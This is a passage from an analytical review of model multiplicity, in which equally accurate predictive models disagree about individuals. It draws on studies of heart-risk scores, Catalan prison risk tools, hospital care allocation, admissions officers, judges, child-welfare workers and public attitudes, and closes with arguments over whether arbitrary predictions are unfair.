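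Chance also affects fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model further for a particular task. *ExpGuard* (2026), which presents a model for detecting harmful prompts and responses in specialised fields, reports three training runs with different seeds. The F1 scores ranged only from 85.0 to 85.7 on public test sets of prompts, and all three runs scored 93.3 on the study's own test set. The paper describes these results as remarkably consistent, but models with equal scores can still disagree about individual cases, as in the ten-applicant example.

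### Comparing choices with chance

It would be useful to rank all these choices by how many people they affect, but the individual-level percentages count different things.

| Study | What varied | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi | Method of filling in missing values | People about whom any two good models conflict | 14% to 24% |
| Lee and colleagues | Use of race, with resampling | Applicants about whom more than 2.5% of models depart from the majority | 31% with race, 42% without |
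| *AutoScreen-FW* | Language model | Résumés on which three models are not unanimous | 39% |
| *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* | Detail in the prompt | Posts whose flag changes at any level of detail | 4% to 5% |
| Chen and Xiao | Presentation of the résumé | Decisions between two candidates that reverse | 30% and 41% |

Only Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi limited the comparison to models that met a common standard of performance. Lee's models were similar on average, and the others were not matched. The populations also differ. Random posts include many easy cases, while a choice between two similar candidates is hard by design. The table therefore does not show that the choice of language model matters more than the wording of a prompt.

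A fair comparison has to vary several factors for the same people and count the changes in their predictions in the same way. The admissions study by Lee and colleagues does this for one choice, whether to use race, and one source of chance, the sample of training data. Instability was 66% higher in an even mixture of models with and without race than among only the models that used race. The mixture contains the effects of both the choice and chance, so this increase doesn't show that the choice matters more.

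The reported figures allow a rough separation, provided that instability means the average probability that two models disagree about an applicant. If this is 1 for models with race, it is 1.39 for models without race and 1.66 for the mixture:

- Average instability within the two kinds of model: (1 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.195
- Extra instability from mixing them: 1.66 − 1.195 = 0.465
- Share due to the choice about race: 0.465 / 1.66 = 28%

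Resampling the training data accounts for the remaining 72% of the variation in individual results. Removing race accounted for less, even though it cut underrepresented applicants' chances of reaching the top group by more than half. But removing race systematically shifted places from some groups to others, whereas resampling moved applicants both in and out of the top group.

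## Evidence from hospital and prison records

Many experiments on multiplicity use benchmark datasets that nobody relies on for real decisions. Researchers have also studied records from hospitals, general practices and prisons, where staff already use similar models to help decide who gets a drug, a place on a care programme or parole.

### Testing a patient's risk score

A doctor may consider prescribing a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, if a model puts a patient's risk of heart disease at 10% or more. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, ask how different a patient's score might have been if the developers had happened to collect data on other patients. They recommend a check based on the bootstrap. The developer:

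1. uses the finished model to estimate every patient's risk;
2. draws a bootstrap sample as large as the original dataset;
3. builds a new model on that sample, repeating the original procedure as closely as possible, including how it filled in missing values and chose settings;
4. uses the new model to estimate the risk of every patient in the original data;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models;
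6. stores all the estimates together;
7. works out how far each patient's new estimates are from the original one, on average.

Suppose the original model gives a patient a risk of 20%, and three new models give her 14%, 22% and 30%. The differences are 6, 2 and 10 percentage points, so her average difference is 6 points.

Riley and colleagues tried this on 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They fitted a logistic regression with eight features, such as age and blood pressure. They then repeated the process with a random sample of 500 of these patients.

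| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,851 | 35 |
| C-statistic of the original model | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| New estimates for a patient originally at 20% | 15% to 25% | about 0% to 80% |
| Average difference, all patients | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Average difference, least stable patient | 2.7 points | 14 points |

The C-statistic is the share of all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived in which the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died. The small study's model looks slightly better by this measure. Its bootstrap versions also had similar scores, with 95% between 0.77 and 0.82. Large changes in one patient's estimate hardly affect the C-statistic because it averages over so many pairs.

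An unstable estimate changes a patient's treatment only if it crosses the threshold at which doctors act. In the small study, some patients with an original estimate of 20% had a 15–20% chance that another model would put their estimate below a 10% threshold.

Riley and colleagues warn that the check may understate instability when the original sample is small and unrepresentative. The check also covers only one pipeline. A developer could add procedural sources of variation by choosing at random among reasonable methods in step 3. Riley and colleagues think this is usually unnecessary, but studies that compare methods on the same patients give some reason to disagree.

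### Nineteen estimates of the same risk

The largest such study, *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020), compared 19 models that estimate a person's risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years, including QRISK3, an existing British risk score. It used the records of 3.6 million patients at 391 general practices in England. The models all had C-statistics of about 0.87.

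Their estimates for individuals were much further apart. For patients with a risk of about 10% according to QRISK3, a random forest gave estimates between 2.9% and 9.2%, and a neural network gave estimates between 2.4% and 7.2%. QRISK3 put 223,815 patients above a treatment threshold of 7.5%. Li and colleagues report that 57.8% of them would fall below it under another model.

That last figure overstates the disagreement between equally good models. Most patients' records end before ten years, because the patient moves away or dies of something else, or because data collection ends. QRISK3 is a survival model, which counts such patients only for the time they were observed. The standard machine-learning models treated these patients as if they had stayed healthy for the full ten years, and so underestimated risk. The forest's and the network's ranges lie entirely below QRISK3's 10%, as expected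 from this bias.

The C-statistic cannot detect the problem because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. If a model halved everyone's QRISK3 score, its C-statistic would stay the same, but everyone who had scored between 7.5% and 15% would drop below the threshold. A developer could find and correct this error by comparing predicted risks with observed rates.

Some disagreement would remain after the correction. Halving the scores would move patients at 9.5–10.5% to 4.75–5.25%, still a narrow band. The forest instead spread these patients over a threefold range, so it must also have ranked many of them differently. Li and colleagues also found that removing patients with incomplete records changed the size of the estimates but not how much they varied. The study doesn't show how many treatment decisions would still differ among models if the bias were removed.

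Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, avoided the problem of incomplete follow-up by studying a diagnosis. Their 6,087 patients had leg symptoms that suggested deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can be fatal if it travels to the lungs, and 19% had one. The team trained five models on the same six features. Ordinary logistic regression, a neural network and ridge regression (a form of logistic regression that pulls extreme estimates towards the average) all had a C-statistic of 0.84.

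Because missing a clot is so dangerous, the team set the threshold for further tests at a risk of only 2%. For one patient, ordinary regression gave 1.1%, the neural network 1.2% and ridge regression 2.8%, so of these three, only ridge regression would have sent the patient for tests. Another patient's estimates ranged from 3% to 37%, but all five models would have sent that patient for tests. Judging by the reported error rates, ordinary regression cleared about a quarter of all patients, while ridge regression cleared nobody because none of its estimates fell below 2%.

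Although these two regressions have equal C-statistics, a hospital could choose between them by checking which one gives more accurate probabilities near 2%. The paper describes the neural network's probabilities as accurate across the whole range, but also reports that about 5% of the patients the network cleared had a clot. If the probabilities were accurate, that share could not have exceeded 2%.

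Less visible choices, such as the metric developers use to tune a model's settings, can also matter. In *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, changing this metric left overall performance stable, but the resulting models classified many patients differently. One response is to show the uncertainty by presenting an interval around each patient's estimate. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* recommends this, but adds that explaining such intervals to patients is difficult and not always appropriate.

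### Seventy-eight models for Catalan prisons

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. It is a logistic regression with 43 features. Twenty describe the past, such as the age at which a person first committed a crime, and 23 can change, such as education or drug use. The tool sorts prisoners into low, medium and high risk. Prison staff consider the result in their evaluations, which inform decisions about parole, conditions of imprisonment and rehabilitation.

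To study alternatives, Singh and Castillo first had to establish who had reoffended. Working with researchers at the Catalan Department of Justice, they wrote an algorithm to identify people who committed a new crime within five years of release and were imprisoned for it. Returning to prison for a crime committed before the earlier sentence does not count. The algorithm's labels matched the official ones for all releases from 2010 to 2015. The resulting dataset covers 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi's current training data.

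Their models are points systems: each feature adds a whole number of points, and a total above a threshold predicts reoffending. They set two further requirements:

- **Progress must never count against a prisoner.** If someone stops using drugs, for example, the score can fall or stay the same but cannot rise.
- **Error rates must be similar across groups.** Among models within one percentage point of the best error they had found, they searched for those with the smallest gaps by age, sex and nationality.

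They ran the search from ten random seeds, kept 78 models, and then tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom reoffended.

Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. If the models were about 65% accurate, like those from which the search started, the lower bound on their average agreement would have been 54%. The reported figures imply that a random pair of models disagreed roughly 30% of the time about the remaining 30% of people. Most of these people had scores close to the threshold.

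This is far more agreement than Cooper and colleagues found with random forests on COMPAS. The points given for the same feature varied widely across the 78 models, so the models were not near-copies. Singh and Castillo suggest that their two requirements may have helped by ruling out many models that would otherwise qualify. That is plausible, but they don't report how much the models would have disagreed without the requirements.

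Another possible explanation is that all 78 models learned from the same records. Cooper and colleagues drew a new sample for every model, and Frohnapfel and colleagues showed that reusing one sample can hide conflict. The 78 models also shared the same features and model class. Singh and Castillo leave open whether another model that meets all their requirements would reverse a particular person's prediction.

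### Giving each person the lowest score

For about 30% of the people released in 2019, the prediction would depend on which of the 78 models the prison uses. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest of the 78 scores, so that someone is flagged as a likely reoffender only if every model flags them.

| | Accuracy | Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Share of reoffenders missed |
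|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, as used | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Average single points system, before the search for smaller gaps | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The test data contained about 545 reoffenders and 1,336 people who did not reoffend. Compared with the average single model, the policy therefore wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people and missed about 77 more reoffenders. It also had a higher balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for reoffenders and the accuracy for others) than averaging the models, drawing one at random or taking the highest score.

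The improvement in accuracy may have little to do with multiplicity. The single models flagged too many people in 2019, including 43% of non-reoffenders, compared with 26% in the training data. This was partly because the training data for 2015 to 2018 included only people who had reoffended, since the others had not yet been out for five years. Any rule that flags fewer people would correct some of these errors. Singh and Castillo don't compare their policy with the simplest such rule, a single model with a higher threshold.

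Their legal argument rests on *favor rei*, the principle that doubt should count in the defendant's favour, rather than on the gain in accuracy. Spanish prison law calls for a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour, so they argue that the law itself treats the answer as uncertain. A prisoner usually can't see how the model works, let alone find an equally good one that gives a lower score. The policy automatically gives prisoners what a successful objection would have achieved, and each score still comes from a single model that people can read.

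Singh and Castillo limit the argument to punitive decisions and acknowledge the harm to public safety. The size of that harm depends partly on how many models the developer keeps, because adding a model can lower a person's lowest score but never raise it. A prison that adopted the policy would need a rule for which models to include.

### Two hundred and fifty places for a thousand patients

Unlike a prison, which can classify any number of people as low risk, a hospital programme may have only a fixed number of places. Jain and colleagues simulated this situation with data from a hospital that had used predictions to choose patients for extra care. The data are semi-synthetic, meaning that they imitate the real records to protect privacy. In one version, 1,000 patients compete for 250 places, and about 320 of them qualify because they will have at least two chronic illnesses in the following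 year. Each model gives the places to the patients with the highest scores.

The team produced comparable models in four ways:

- **Changing features:** they built points systems that each used a different small set of features.
- **Bootstrapping:** they trained neural networks on resampled data.
- **Shuffling:** they changed the order of the training data on every pass, and counted the network after each pass as a separate model.
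- **Perturbing weights:** they adjusted a trained network to raise the score of one patient after another, as far as the tolerance allowed.

For each method, they kept the models whose loss was within 0.01 of the lowest. About 87–88% of the selected patients qualified with every method. The table gives averages over 250 simulations.

| | Changing features | Bootstrapping | Shuffling | Perturbing weights |
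|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,674 | 997 | 959 | 999 |
| Distinct selections of patients | 502 | 997 | 75 | 54 |
| Agreement between two selections | 95% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Qualified patients never selected | 10% | 16% | 29% | 27% |
| Qualified patients selected by only some models | 80% | 41% | 5% | 8% |
| Qualified patients always selected | 10% | 43% | 66% | 65% |

Chance can affect more places than 95% agreement makes it seem. Two selections that agree on 95% of the 1,000 patients differ on 50, of whom 25 have a place only in the first and 25 only in the second. One in ten of the 250 places therefore goes to a different person. With 99% agreement, one in fifty does.

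The number of distinct selections is a poor guide to how much they differ, because two selections count as distinct even if they differ by only one patient. Bootstrapping gave almost twice as many distinct selections as changing features, but its selections were more alike and left out more of the qualified patients.

These results do not clearly show that pipeline choices, such as which features to use, matter more than chance, such as the order of the data. The feature method also used a different model class from the other three methods. Shuffling took its models from successive passes through the data, so each model started from the weights of the one before. Networks trained separately from new starting weights might have differed more.

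The share of qualified patients who never get a place depends heavily on how scarce places are. A single selection gave about 219 of the 250 places to qualified patients and left out the other 101, or 32% of those who qualified. Across all 75 selections made by shuffling, 29% were still never selected. When Jain and colleagues offered 100 places and set a looser standard that about 550 patients met, between 46% and 81% of qualified patients were never selected, depending on the method. With 500 places for about 190 qualified patients, fewer than 3% were never selected.

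### Selections that would have done equally well

Jain and colleagues compare these results with every selection that would have served the same number of qualified patients. They call the existence of many such selections allocation multiplicity. If n people compete for k places, n′ of them qualify and a selection includes k′ qualified people, the number of equally useful selections is:

C(n′, k′) × C(n − n′, k − k′)

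Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a group of a. The first part counts the ways to choose the qualified people, and the second counts the ways to choose the rest.

In the ten-applicant example, six people repaid and four defaulted. Each model approved five of those who repaid and one who defaulted, so there are C(6, 5) × C(4, 1) = 6 × 4 = 24 equally useful selections. The three models produced three of these. All three approved E, H and I, but each of them misses out in 4 of the 24 selections. J, whom every model refused, gets a loan in 6. If 50 of 100 people are qualified, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to fill 25 places with 21 qualified people and 4 unqualified people, all equally useful.

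In the hospital simulation, two random selections from the full set agree on 80% of patients. A qualified patient appears in 219/320 = 68% of the selections, so two of them agree on her 57% of the time. An unqualified patient appears in about 5% of the selections, so two of them agree on her 91% of the time. The average, weighted by group size, is 80%. The models' selections agreed at least 95% of the time, so they covered only a small part of the full set.

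But a hospital could not draw one of these selections, because it doesn't know in advance who will qualify. An ordinary lottery would give only about 32% of places to qualified patients, instead of 88%. Some of the gap between 80% and 95% therefore comes from what nobody can yet predict, and a wider search for models would not close that part. Jain and colleagues accept that many of the equally useful selections may be hard to find with present information, and they see the comparison as a reason to collect better information.

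A partial lottery can also vary which patients are selected. The hospital gave three quarters of the places to the patients with the highest scores and filled the rest by a lottery among those next in line, with better odds for higher scores. This lowered the share of places that went to qualified patients by about one percentage point. Two such selections agreed on about 94% of patients, slightly less than when the team changed features.

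The team also tried an ensemble that averages the models' scores and selects the patients with the highest averages. These patients were older than those in a typical equally useful selection. Older people are more likely to have several chronic illnesses, so good models tend to give them higher scores, and averaging preserves that shared tendency. The ensemble is therefore unrepresentative of the full set of equally useful selections, where a random draw gives a qualified 30-year-old the same chance as a qualified 80-year-old. But a hospital that can't tell which young patients will fall ill still has a reason to favour older ones.

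A pattern shared by all the models is harder to defend when it disadvantages patients of one race. None of the models used race as a feature, yet among equally sick patients, all of them tended to give Black patients lower scores than White patients. Jain and colleagues looked for the selection in which the Black and White patients given places were closest in health. Even in that selection, the Black patients had 1.12 to 1.19 times as many chronic illnesses as the White patients, depending on the method, so switching to another of these models would not have removed the disparity.

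### Conflicting predictions and shared mistakes

These studies raise two concerns. The models may disagree about a person, so the result depends on which one an institution happens to use. Or all the models may exclude the same person, so changing the model would not help. If several hospitals used such models, the same patients could be turned away everywhere, which researchers call outcome homogenization. High agreement between models eases the first concern but can be a sign of the second.

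In *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026) trained five models to predict which Covid-19 patients would die, using records of 4,377 people from five Brazilian hospitals. The models' C-statistics were all 0.85 or 0.86. In the test data, all five models were right for 66.5% of patients, all five were wrong for 11.5%, and they disagreed on the remaining 22%.

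The models shared more mistakes than chance would explain. These figures imply an average error rate of at most 29%. If five models with that error rate made mistakes independently, all five would be wrong about only 0.2% of patients. The patients whom every model got wrong differed from those whom every model got right in age, breathing rate and several blood measurements. The models apparently learned the same patterns and failed on patients who did not fit those patterns.

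The Catalan results similarly show how often every model wrongly flagged the same person. The lowest-score policy flags a person only if all 78 models do, and it flagged 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend, or about 370 people. It also flagged about 375 people who did reoffend. So about half of the people flagged by every model did not reoffend, and the policy could not prevent those errors.

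Reducing the number of qualified patients with no chance of a place can increase the number whose result depends on the model, or the reverse. In the hospital simulation, changing features left only 10% of qualified patients with no chance, but the result depended on the model for 80%. With shuffling, those figures were 29% and 5%. A hospital that wants consistent decisions would prefer the results of shuffling, while a qualified patient whom the usual model overlooks would be better off if the features were changed.

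### Retrained models and models in use

These studies use real institutional records or imitations of them, but researchers trained most of the models themselves. RisCanvi and QRISK3 are exceptions. The 91% agreement in Catalonia is for 78 models that no prison has used, so it doesn't show how stable RisCanvi's own scores are.

The reported error rates imply that RisCanvi flagged about 155 of the people released in 2019 and the lowest-score policy flagged about 750, so the two disagreed on at least 31% of people. They would count as equally good by accuracy, which was 71.5% for RisCanvi and 71.2% for the policy. But RisCanvi's balanced accuracy was 55%, compared with 71% for the policy, because RisCanvi missed most of the people who reoffended.

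Staff also influence the decisions based on these scores. The hospital whose data Jain and colleagues used automatically enrolled patients with scores in the top 3% and referred others in the top 45% to their doctors, who could enrol them if there was room. In Catalonia, evaluation teams can lower a person's risk level if they give reasons, but Singh and Castillo cite press reports that prosecutors have still used the tool's original high score to argue against parole. A change of model could therefore change someone's score without changing the decision, or affect the decision even after staff have lowered the person's risk level. None of these studies measured how often either happens.

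## How officials and the public respond

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether officials decide differently when they see a different model's score. They ran the experiment during a real admissions round at the selective American university that supplied the data on removing race from applicant ranking.

### One applicant, two possible scores

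The team trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. Both combined many decision trees and used the same features, but Model 1 was trained on data from the 2020–21 admissions cycle and Model 2 on data from that cycle and the one before. On early applications from the following year, their C-statistics were 0.81 and 0.82. A developer could have defended choosing either model, since Model 2 had more data but some of it was older.

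Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10, with each number covering a tenth of applicants (a decile). The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, though 45% of these disagreements were by a single decile. The officers saw one model's score for each applicant, chosen at random, and didn't know which model had produced it. Deliberately giving some applicants worse scores would have been unethical, but no applicant received a score from a model known to be inferior.

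Lee, Alvero and colleagues define algorithmic sensitivity as the average change in the chance of a favourable decision when officials see the higher of two scores for a person instead of the lower one:

AS = average of [Y(H) − Y(L)] over all applicants whose two scores differ

Y(H) is 1 if the university would admit the applicant after its officers saw the higher score, and 0 if it would not. Y(L) is the same for the lower score. Nobody can observe both for one applicant, but the random draw makes the applicants shown with higher and lower scores comparable. To estimate the average, the team:

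1. set aside the 5,240 applicants with identical scores, leaving 14,305;
2. took those whom Model 1 scored higher, and found that the university admitted 4.48% when officers saw Model 1's score and 4.20% when they saw Model 2's, a difference of 0.29 percentage points before rounding;
3. took those whom Model 2 scored higher, and found admission rates of 4.27% with the higher score and 3.71% with the lower, a difference of 0.56 points;
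4. averaged the two differences, weighted by the size of each group, which gave 0.42 points.

The estimated difference was 0.42 points, with a standard error of 0.33 points and a 95% interval from −0.23 to 1.07 points. If the choice of score had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would turn up about 21% of the time (p = 0.21).

The university admitted only 5.44% of applicants, so an effect of 1.07 percentage points, the top of the interval, would be about a fifth of the overall rate. Among applicants with two different scores, roughly 4.0% were admitted when officers saw the lower score. For them, the estimated effect of 0.42 points is a relative increase of 11% in the chance of admission, and the top of the interval is an increase of 27%. The experiment rules out the possibility that scores largely determine admission, but not that they have a modest influence.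 If the true effect were 0.42 points, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in four.

If officers relied on the scores, the effect should also grow with the gap between them. The table combines the admission rates for both directions of disagreement. (The effects that Lee, Alvero and colleagues list by gap have the wrong sign wherever Model 1 gave the higher score, so the differences here come from the admission rates printed beside them.)

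| Gap in deciles | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 5.1% | 4.6% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | 3.7% | 4.9% | +1.2 |
| 3 | 2,213 | 1.6% | 4.0% | +2.4 |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.3% | 3.7% | +0.4 |
| 5 | 462 | 4.7% | 0.4% | −4.3 |

Lee, Alvero and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern, and correcting the signs does not change that. But the difference at three deciles is more than three times its standard error, which is less reassuring than the overall average. The reversal at five deciles is based on only about a dozen admissions, and it is hard to see why a higher score would hurt an applicant.

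The team also looked at applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, a group with a better chance of admission. The team reports an average effect of −0.5 points, but its admission rates imply +0.5. The standard error is about one point, so an effect of two points in either direction is possible.

### Why the officers' decisions changed so little

The university admitted more applicants at each higher score, but this doesn't show that officers used the scores. They also read essays and recommendation letters, and could have favoured the same people without a model. Since every application came with a score, the experiment can't show whether officers ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences. If officers ignored the scores, the result is weak evidence about institutions where officials take scores seriously.

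The setting also made a small effect likely, because the officers were experienced, the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to focus, and no score automatically admitted or eliminated anyone. But at the hospital that automatically enrolled patients in the top 3%, a different score could change the decision before any doctor looked at the file. Two models that differed in their features or model class, rather than their training years, might also have disagreed about other applicants.

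An average effect can hide effects in opposite directions. Some officers may trust a high score while others react against it, so one applicant gains a place and another loses one. The average effect would then be close to zero, even though both results depended on the choice of model.

### Judges

Most field studies of risk scores compare officials who see a score with officials who don't. These studies show how much weight officials give to a model's output, but they don't measure algorithmic sensitivity.

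In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges decide at a first hearing whether an arrested person must pay cash bail to go free. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in which staff gave the judge an algorithmic tool's risk assessment only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and a defence lawyer sometimes described the person's job and family. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data from the trial and found that the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the assessment and 24.5% of cases with it.

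*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the same tool in Utah, where judges decided from case files without a hearing. Their decisions differed from the recommendation in 57.7% of cases without the assessment and 51.7% with it. Agreement rose by about six percentage points, as it did in Wisconsin. Utah's judges were much stricter than the tool, and seeing its advice raised the share of people they released without cash bail from 18.3% to 23.6%. In Wisconsin the use of bail hardly changed, because the extra agreement came from both stricter and more lenient decisions.

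The Wisconsin counts also allow a rough guess at the effect of changing a recommendation. Seeing the recommendation raised the use of bail from 43% to 52% where the tool recommended bail, and lowered it from 15% to 11% where the tool recommended release. If both effects applied to the same defendant, switching the recommendation would change her chance of bail by about 12 points, with a margin of error of about eight points. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two groups of defendants differ. Still, two models that give opposite recommendations may well affect a decision more than two models whose scores differ by a decile.

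Lee, Alvero and colleagues also review research on how judges use their discretion. In Virginia, higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. In Kentucky, the score set a recommended default for bail, and judges overrode it with harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. If that pattern holds, a new model that lowered scores equally in both groups might help white defendants more.

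### Child-welfare workers

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. A software fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with those the model should have produced. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30% of the others.

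The workers could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which sometimes contradicted the displayed score. Multiplicity gives them less evidence for questioning a score. If two sound models use the same correct records and return scores of 9 and 15, a worker has no faulty entry to find.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. Randomly chosen teams could see a risk score, which they looked at after forming an initial view. They welcomed scores that matched their view and usually explained away those that did not, for instance by saying the model gave too much weight to a family's history. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated them, and one worker called a 12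 "a very neutral number". The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had meant to close a report but decided to pursue it because the score was high.

In the admissions experiment, the models disagreed most often about applicants in the middle of the range. If other officials also ignore middling scores, many of these disagreements will not affect decisions. The risk would be greatest when one model puts a family in the middle and another puts it near the top.

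A tool can affect outcomes even when officials rarely follow its scores. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly gave child-protection workers access to an algorithm and found that child injuries, measured by hospital admissions, fell by 29% in a sample of 4,681. The workers became better at examining other information that the algorithm emphasised, so part of its value may have come from directing their attention.

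### A survey of the public

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked people who might be subject to such models what they thought of multiplicity. They recruited American adults through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and analysed 358 responses. Each participant considered one of eight uses of AI: offering preventive care, detecting tumours, putting employees on probation, selecting people for tax audits, upgrading airline passengers, rebooking them from full flights, giving customers early access to an app, or removing fake reviews. The participants:

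1. learned about multiplicity from two models that sort pictures of cats and dogs equally well but make different mistakes;
2. read about one use of AI and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether it would make good decisions, whether it would make fair decisions, whether using it was appropriate, and whether they would feel comfortable if it made a decision about them;
3. learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often as the first but sometimes disagreed with the first, and wrote down what should happen in those cases;
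4. rated the same four statements again;
5. chose eight times between two ways of resolving the disagreement, some of which had a small cost.

The average rating did not change detectably between steps 2 and 4 (p = 0.70). Ratings of the decisions fell by about 0.12 points per statement, while ratings of the use of AI rose by about 0.13. Meyer and colleagues had not predicted this split. They conclude that people see multiplicity as a threat to fair outcomes but not as a reason to avoid the model, though changes this small on a seven-point scale are weak evidence for that conclusion.

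The lack of an overall change is also weak evidence, because participants had already learned that multiplicity is common when they gave their first rating. The second rating could only capture the effect of hearing that it applied to this case. Participants also did not learn that a decision about themselves depended on the choice of model. Meyer and colleagues expect that learning this would lower the ratings.

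Participants had much clearer views about what to do when models disagree. The table shows how often they chose each response when it was one of the two on offer, so 50% means that they were neutral about it. (The middle four figures follow from the differences that Meyer and colleagues report.)

| When the two models disagree | Chosen |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
| Train a more complex model and use its output | 60% |
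| Give the person the favourable outcome | 58% |
| Use the first model's decision | 42% |
| Give the person the unfavourable outcome | 33% |
| Choose at random | 28% |

In step 3, before anyone had seen the list of options, 244 of the 358 participants suggested involving a person and only ten suggested a random choice, so the list did not create the preference for human experts. Support for human experts was about ten points higher when the stakes were high. A random choice was more popular for rewards, such as seat upgrades, than for punishments.

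Participants also preferred the first model's decision to a random one, although someone who deals with the system once and can't predict either result has little reason to prefer it. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may value the predictability of a fixed model, or being able to hold someone accountable for it.

### Acceptable and justified

Institutions have practical reasons to care about these preferences, because people may not trust or cooperate with a procedure they dislike. Singh and Castillo mention unpopularity as a drawback of using random choice in prisons. But popularity doesn't settle whether a procedure is justified. The survey did not tell participants how consistent the human experts would be, and the evidence from Kentucky suggests that human discretion can add unfairness. The survey also did not explain the case for a lottery, which is that it gives people with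 equal claims an equal chance. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether participants would still object after a fuller explanation.

The fairness ratings have the same limitation. People who don't object to multiplicity may think it is harmless, or they may not have understood how it could affect them. Meyer and colleagues list this lack of understanding as one possible explanation.

Officials' behaviour does not establish whether their decisions are fair either. Admissions officers might make the same decision whichever model's score they see, and that decision could still be unfair, for example if they undervalue the same kinds of applicants as past officers did.

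## Whether arbitrary predictions are unfair

A refused loan applicant who learns about model multiplicity might argue as follows:

1. The lender could have used an equally good model that would have approved me.
2. Nobody can give a reason for using this model instead of that one.
3. Anyone who refuses me something important owes me such a reason.
4. The lender therefore had no justification for refusing me.

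Black and colleagues think this complaint could be made against any decision based on a model chosen only for its accuracy. Lee, Alvero and colleagues point out that an arbitrary prediction makes a decision arbitrary only if it affects the decision, and in their admissions experiment it may have had little effect. But if the lender's model decides alone, the argument's success depends on whether its three premises are true.

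### Is there an equally good model?

The first premise can be met too easily. Suppose a lender tests its model on 10,000 past cases, then adds a line of code that approves one particular applicant. The model's accuracy changes by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, so the altered model counts as equally good under any ordinary tolerance. Sokol, Kull and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cross-model Fairness* that very flexible models can give one person almost any prediction without such added code and still perform as well overall. If such models count, everyone the lender refuses has the same complaint, including people who would almost certainly default.

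It is more reasonable to count only the models the lender might have built without knowing whom they would favour. In the ten-applicant example, A can then object to Model 1 because Models 2 and 3 approve her, but J cannot object because all three models refuse J's application.

The complaint is also stronger when the models disagree more. If 99 of 100 such models refuse an applicant, the lender can reply that its choice of model made almost no difference and that it refused her because of what is in her file. The lender can't say this if the models split evenly.

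The second premise is true in one sense and false in another. A lender has a reason to use one of its accurate models but may have no reason to use Model 1 in particular, just as a shopper who needs a tin of tomatoes has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take the one on the left. The shopper's choice harms nobody, but the lender's choice between Models 1 and 2 determines whether A or C goes without a loan. Whether the lender needs a further reason for that choice depends on what it owes A and C.

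### What a lender owes the people it refuses

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, reject the third premise for employers and lenders. An applicant who calls a decision arbitrary might mean that it was unpredictable. People have an interest in being able to plan, but Creel and Hellman doubt that this gives them a right to predictable decisions, unless the employer promised this or invited them to rely on stated criteria. She might instead mean that no rule governed the decision, but an algorithm is a set of rules. If she objects that she can't understand the rule, they answer that explanations are valuable for other reasons, such as exposing racial bias or letting her correct a false record.

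Creel and Hellman argue that calling a decision arbitrary most plausibly means that it was unreasonable. A lender might have a duty to act for the good of society or of the applicant, but then the wrong would lie in breaking that duty, whether or not the decision was arbitrary. If the decision is judged by the lender's own aims instead, it is arbitrary if the evidence suggested that the lender's method would serve those aims badly. But it would be odd for an applicant to insist that the lender owed it to her to pursue its own profits efficiently. A lender that uses a poor method loses money, but they conclude that using it does not in itself wrong the people the lender refuses.

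They give a similar answer to the demand to treat like cases alike. Two applicants who are equally likely to repay are alike for the purpose of making money, so a lender that approves only one of them again serves that purpose less well than it could. Refusing someone because of her race wrongs her, but not because the refusal is arbitrary, since racial discrimination can sometimes serve a lender's aims.

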